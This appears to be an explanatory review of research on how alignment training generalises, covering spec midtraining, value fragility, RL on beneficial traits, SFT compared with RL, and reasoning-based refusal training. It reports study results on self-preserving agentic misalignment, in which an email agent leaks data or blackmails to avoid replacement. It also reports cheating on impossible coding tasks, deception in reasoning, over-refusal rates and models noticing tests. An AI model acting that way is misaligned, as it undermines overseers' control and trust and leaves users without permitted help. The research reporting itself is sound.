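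*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an online post, argues that overfitting isn't the main obstacle. Becoming more capable generally lowers a model's training loss, but becoming better aligned doesn't. For example, an assistant that stops flattering people may get worse scores from graders who enjoy flattery. Regularization wouldn't correct this, because the scores themselves reward flattery.

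### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Some AI companies write a spec, a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They usually teach it by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before this fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model is trained on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

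In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

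The first model came to prefer affordable items in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats generalized less well.

Memorizing the chats can't explain the difference, because both models trained on the same chats and no chat about cheese contains an opinion on transportation. The documents may have reduced memorization, since a preference the model already predicts leaves less to store. But both specs explained the same preferences, so this effect should have been similar in both models. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, the examples fit both values equally well, so the model's prior bias determined which one it learned, and here the documents had set that bias.

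Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts unethically to preserve itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only single chat exchanges, in which the model had no tools and did not discover that it might be replaced.

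| Misaligned actions (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. The spec directly addressed self-preservation, so the form of the tests was newer to the model than their subject. The documents also mattered less with enough fine-tuning data. The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning.

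### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues compared specs that give a model reasons for its rules with specs that give it more detailed rules. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. They trained one model for each spec, all on the same amount of text.

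Both longer specs reduced misaligned actions. They differed more in how often models reinterpreted their own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Reasoning that misused the rules (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

A rule is harder to misread when the reason for it is given, which may be why explanations did better here. But the subrules also helped, so part of the benefit of a longer spec probably comes from the extra information it contains.

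### How easily later training overrides the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that a midtrained value can be fragile. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

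When the motives conflicted in later tests, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

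Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples can matter. If a profit-seeking clerk would make a given choice 90% of the time and a charter-following clerk 10% of the time, observing that choice multiplies the odds that the clerk is profit-seeking by nine. Seven such choices multiply the odds by almost five million. The other 98% of the data fit both motives equally well, so they don't change the odds.

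The charter model mostly switched motives, although it could have kept its original one and memorized the 164 exceptions, as Bayat and colleagues' classifier did with exceptions to its shortcut. Choosing the cheapest crew is a simple rule that fits all 8,192 assignments and leaves nothing to memorize. The profit model switched less completely, perhaps because the charter is a more complicated rule. A few exceptions can therefore change a model's motive when a simple rule accounts for them, which is useful if the exceptions are correct but dangerous if they are labeling errors.

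The documents also did little for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the researchers demonstrated five clauses of the charter, while two others appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% for a control model. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Part of this gain came from stories in the documents about clerks applying the two clauses, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the stories with general descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

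None of this was visible in conversation, where the charter model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that hadn't. Some models that wrote out their reasoning quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheapest crew, so memorizing the principle and recalling it at the right moment wasn't enough to make them act on it.

Later training can also weaken a general value more than the examples that taught it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports how well a cheese preference and a broader pro-America preference survived subsequent RL. When the prompts were harmless and the reward did not oppose either preference, the cheese preference stayed between 90.0% and 99.7%, while the pro-America preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Developers who hope that later training will remove the specifics and leave the principle would want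 the opposite result. Teaching reasons may slow the loss, since after ordinary RL on coding the pro-America preference was 77.0% in models with value-grounded rules and 59.5% in models with assigned rules.

### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found that midtraining on documents about AIs made little difference except on tests that resembled those documents. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action, one on the same number about AIs that choose a misaligned action, and one on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training with SFT and RL.

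On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small. In chat tests, the model trained on text about aligned AIs and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on text about aligned AIs. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

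This seems to contradict the results from Li and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discuss a spec and the reasons for it | Describe AIs in fictional scenarios and why they acted as they did |
| Amount | 41 million tokens in the scaling experiment | About 340 million tokens |
| Next stage | Conversations that demonstrate the spec | Mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training |
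| Agentic tests | Agents that may be replaced | Secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks |

The most important difference is probably what the models were trained on after the documents. Li and colleagues found that the documents had much less effect without conversations that demonstrated the same values, and OpenAI never trained its models on such conversations. Its experiment is therefore closer to a test of the documents alone, followed by long training on something else. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the different results, since OpenAI used more.

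The choice of test also matters. In a blackmail scenario that OpenAI took from the same earlier research as the email-agent tests, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did behave better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. No published experiment seems to have varied the documents, the next stage and the tests one at a time.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

RL can also teach general principles, if the reward depends on them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe such an experiment at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks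 about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier but no one can find. A good response retracts the claim.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone with the same amount of computing power. On 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, the trait-trained model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

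Two further runs tested whether the model improved only because its training covered the same subjects as the tests. In one, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health tests. In the other, they trained it only on health conversations, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

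Memorized answers to health questions wouldn't help the model with a coding task, so it must have learned something more general. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) lists competing explanations for this kind of transfer, including that traits with a shared cause change together and that the model learns a simple feature of the data, such as tone or format. Tone alone doesn't easily explain the coding result, because a model can sound careful and still cheat.

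In a control experiment similar to the one with two cheese specs, the researchers trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Both models had the same chance to memorize the prompts, so the difference in results came from the reward.

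Some of the gain came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which often causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

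| Test | Fall in a model without the RL stage | Fall after RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about goals and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the bad medical advice, but it spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. The comparison model had not been through RL, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether training on those traits gave this protection or any long period of RL would have.

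### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

This success may seem to support the popular view that RL generalizes better than SFT, which *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) tested on arithmetic and route-finding, not values. Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules, for instance by making the face cards count as different numbers. Models trained with RL coped better with the new rules than models trained with SFT.

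Later work suggests that the contrast is too simple. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with SFT on reasoning can generalize well to new problems. Kopiczko and colleagues found the same, even when the models memorized their training examples almost completely.

The evidence on values doesn't consistently favor RL or SFT. Jagadeesh and colleagues also used RL to train a model with a reward for general helpfulness, and it didn't improve significantly, so RL isn't enough without the right reward. They didn't try SFT on good responses to the same conversations, which might have worked as well. Li and colleagues got broad generalization with SFT after first training the model on the right documents.

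*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compared SFT and RL directly on the crew-assignment task, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after SFT on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8% after RL without written reasoning on the same kind of assignments. After RL, every model chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. The developers' intended value generalized less well with RL here, even though RL gave the model no responses to memorize.

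Models trained with RL tend to store less about individual examples, as Tan and colleagues found with small adapters. But when the reward fits two motives equally well, storing less doesn't determine which one the model learns.

### Training on written reasons

Developers can also include the reasons in the responses. Kim and Kim's models refused fewer harmless requests when their safety examples gave reasons without a stock refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies how this kind of training changes a model internally. They fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety requests. In one version, each safety response began with reasoning about why the request was safe or harmful.

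| | StrongREJECT, ordinary SFT | StrongREJECT, with reasons | WildJailbreak, ordinary SFT | WildJailbreak, with reasons | Harmless refused, ordinary SFT | Harmless refused, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 | 6.7 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 62.4 | 24.0 |

The first four columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts that got past the model's refusals, and the last two give overrefusal on XSTest. Adding reasons improved both StrongREJECT results and overrefusal in all three models, so the models were not simply refusing more often. Reasons made much less difference on WildJailbreak, where the purpose of the prompts is disguised. The researchers counted overrefusal by matching phrases, so they may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

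They also trained models with ORPO, a preference method that learns from pairs of good and bad responses. These models complied with harmful prompts less often than the other models in almost every test, but they refused about a third of the harmless ones. The ORPO models were trained on a different number of prompts, so this comparison is less controlled.

To see how each model represented refusal, Nguyen and colleagues recorded its internal activations on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At each layer *l*, they calculated a refusal direction:

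$$\hat r^{(l)} = \frac{\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}}{\mu^{(l)}}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation for each kind of prompt, and *μ* is the average size of the activations at that layer. In all three models, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were strongest in the middle layers, then weakened. The direction from training with reasons grew gradually stronger through the network.

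The researchers then copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT. After training with reasons, the largest effect came from one MLP layer near the end of the network, with a score of 0.90. In Gemma, the effects were spread fairly evenly across components after ordinary SFT and less evenly after training with reasons.

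Reasons therefore change how a model produces refusals, but they don't always spread refusal more widely through the network. These measurements also don't show that the model has learned to recognize harm, because if the harmful prompts contain more sensitive words than the harmless ones, the refusal direction will partly reflect those words. The drop in overrefusal is better evidence that the model recognizes harm, because the harmless prompts in XSTest contain sensitive words too.

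### Choosing which cases to teach

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former neural network researcher, describes two ways to vary training. Developers can add new kinds of decisions, such as whether an AI should help a user copy its weights to an outside server. They can also vary the context of each decision, including details that shouldn't matter. In the post's analogy, a network trained on forks with three and five tines may handle one with four, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is much further from its training data.

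The two kinds of variety fix different problems. Writing the same requests in many styles makes style a poor guide to whether a request is harmful, but the model can still rely on the keyword rule if every harmful request contains a sensitive word.

Agentic tasks are a new context of this kind. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. A developer who trains only on chats may therefore be teaching the model to behave well only in chats.

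A commenter on the post about broader training objects that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on important decisions in much this way, and that the model became better at noticing when it was being tested. If so, good scores on similar tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests built from real user conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests.

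How many different cases are enough? *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to replace a single training objective with a family of requirements, each with its own data, measure of error and acceptable error. The question then becomes whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet the others. A textbook result from learning theory gives a rough idea of the numbers. Suppose training can choose among *N* possible rules and accepts one that meets *m* requirements drawn at random. The chance that this rule fails more than a share *ε* of all the requirements is at most

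$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With 1,000 possible rules and *ε* = 5%, this bound is about 3.5% for 200 requirements, but for 100 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Repeating a requirement doesn't count as drawing a new one, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that the developer draws from.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026) make a less optimistic assumption. In their model, an agent follows its training exactly in the cases it trained on, and training affects its behavior in other cases only by changing its bias. Memorizing the trained cases does not harm such an agent, but it also does not improve its behavior in other cases, which depends on how each trained case changes the bias.

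Suppose an assistant should refuse requests with a harm score above 5 out of 10, but it refuses everything above 3, and each correction moves this threshold just far enough to correct the trained case. Teaching the assistant to answer a request that scores 3.1 barely helps, while teaching it to answer one that scores 4.9 removes almost all of the overrefusal. A request that scores 1 changes nothing, because the assistant already answers it. But teaching it to answer a request that scores 7, because this user has a legitimate reason, would move the threshold to 7 for everyone. To prevent this, the developer would have to include the reason in the example, or add refusals of similar requests from users who have no such reason.
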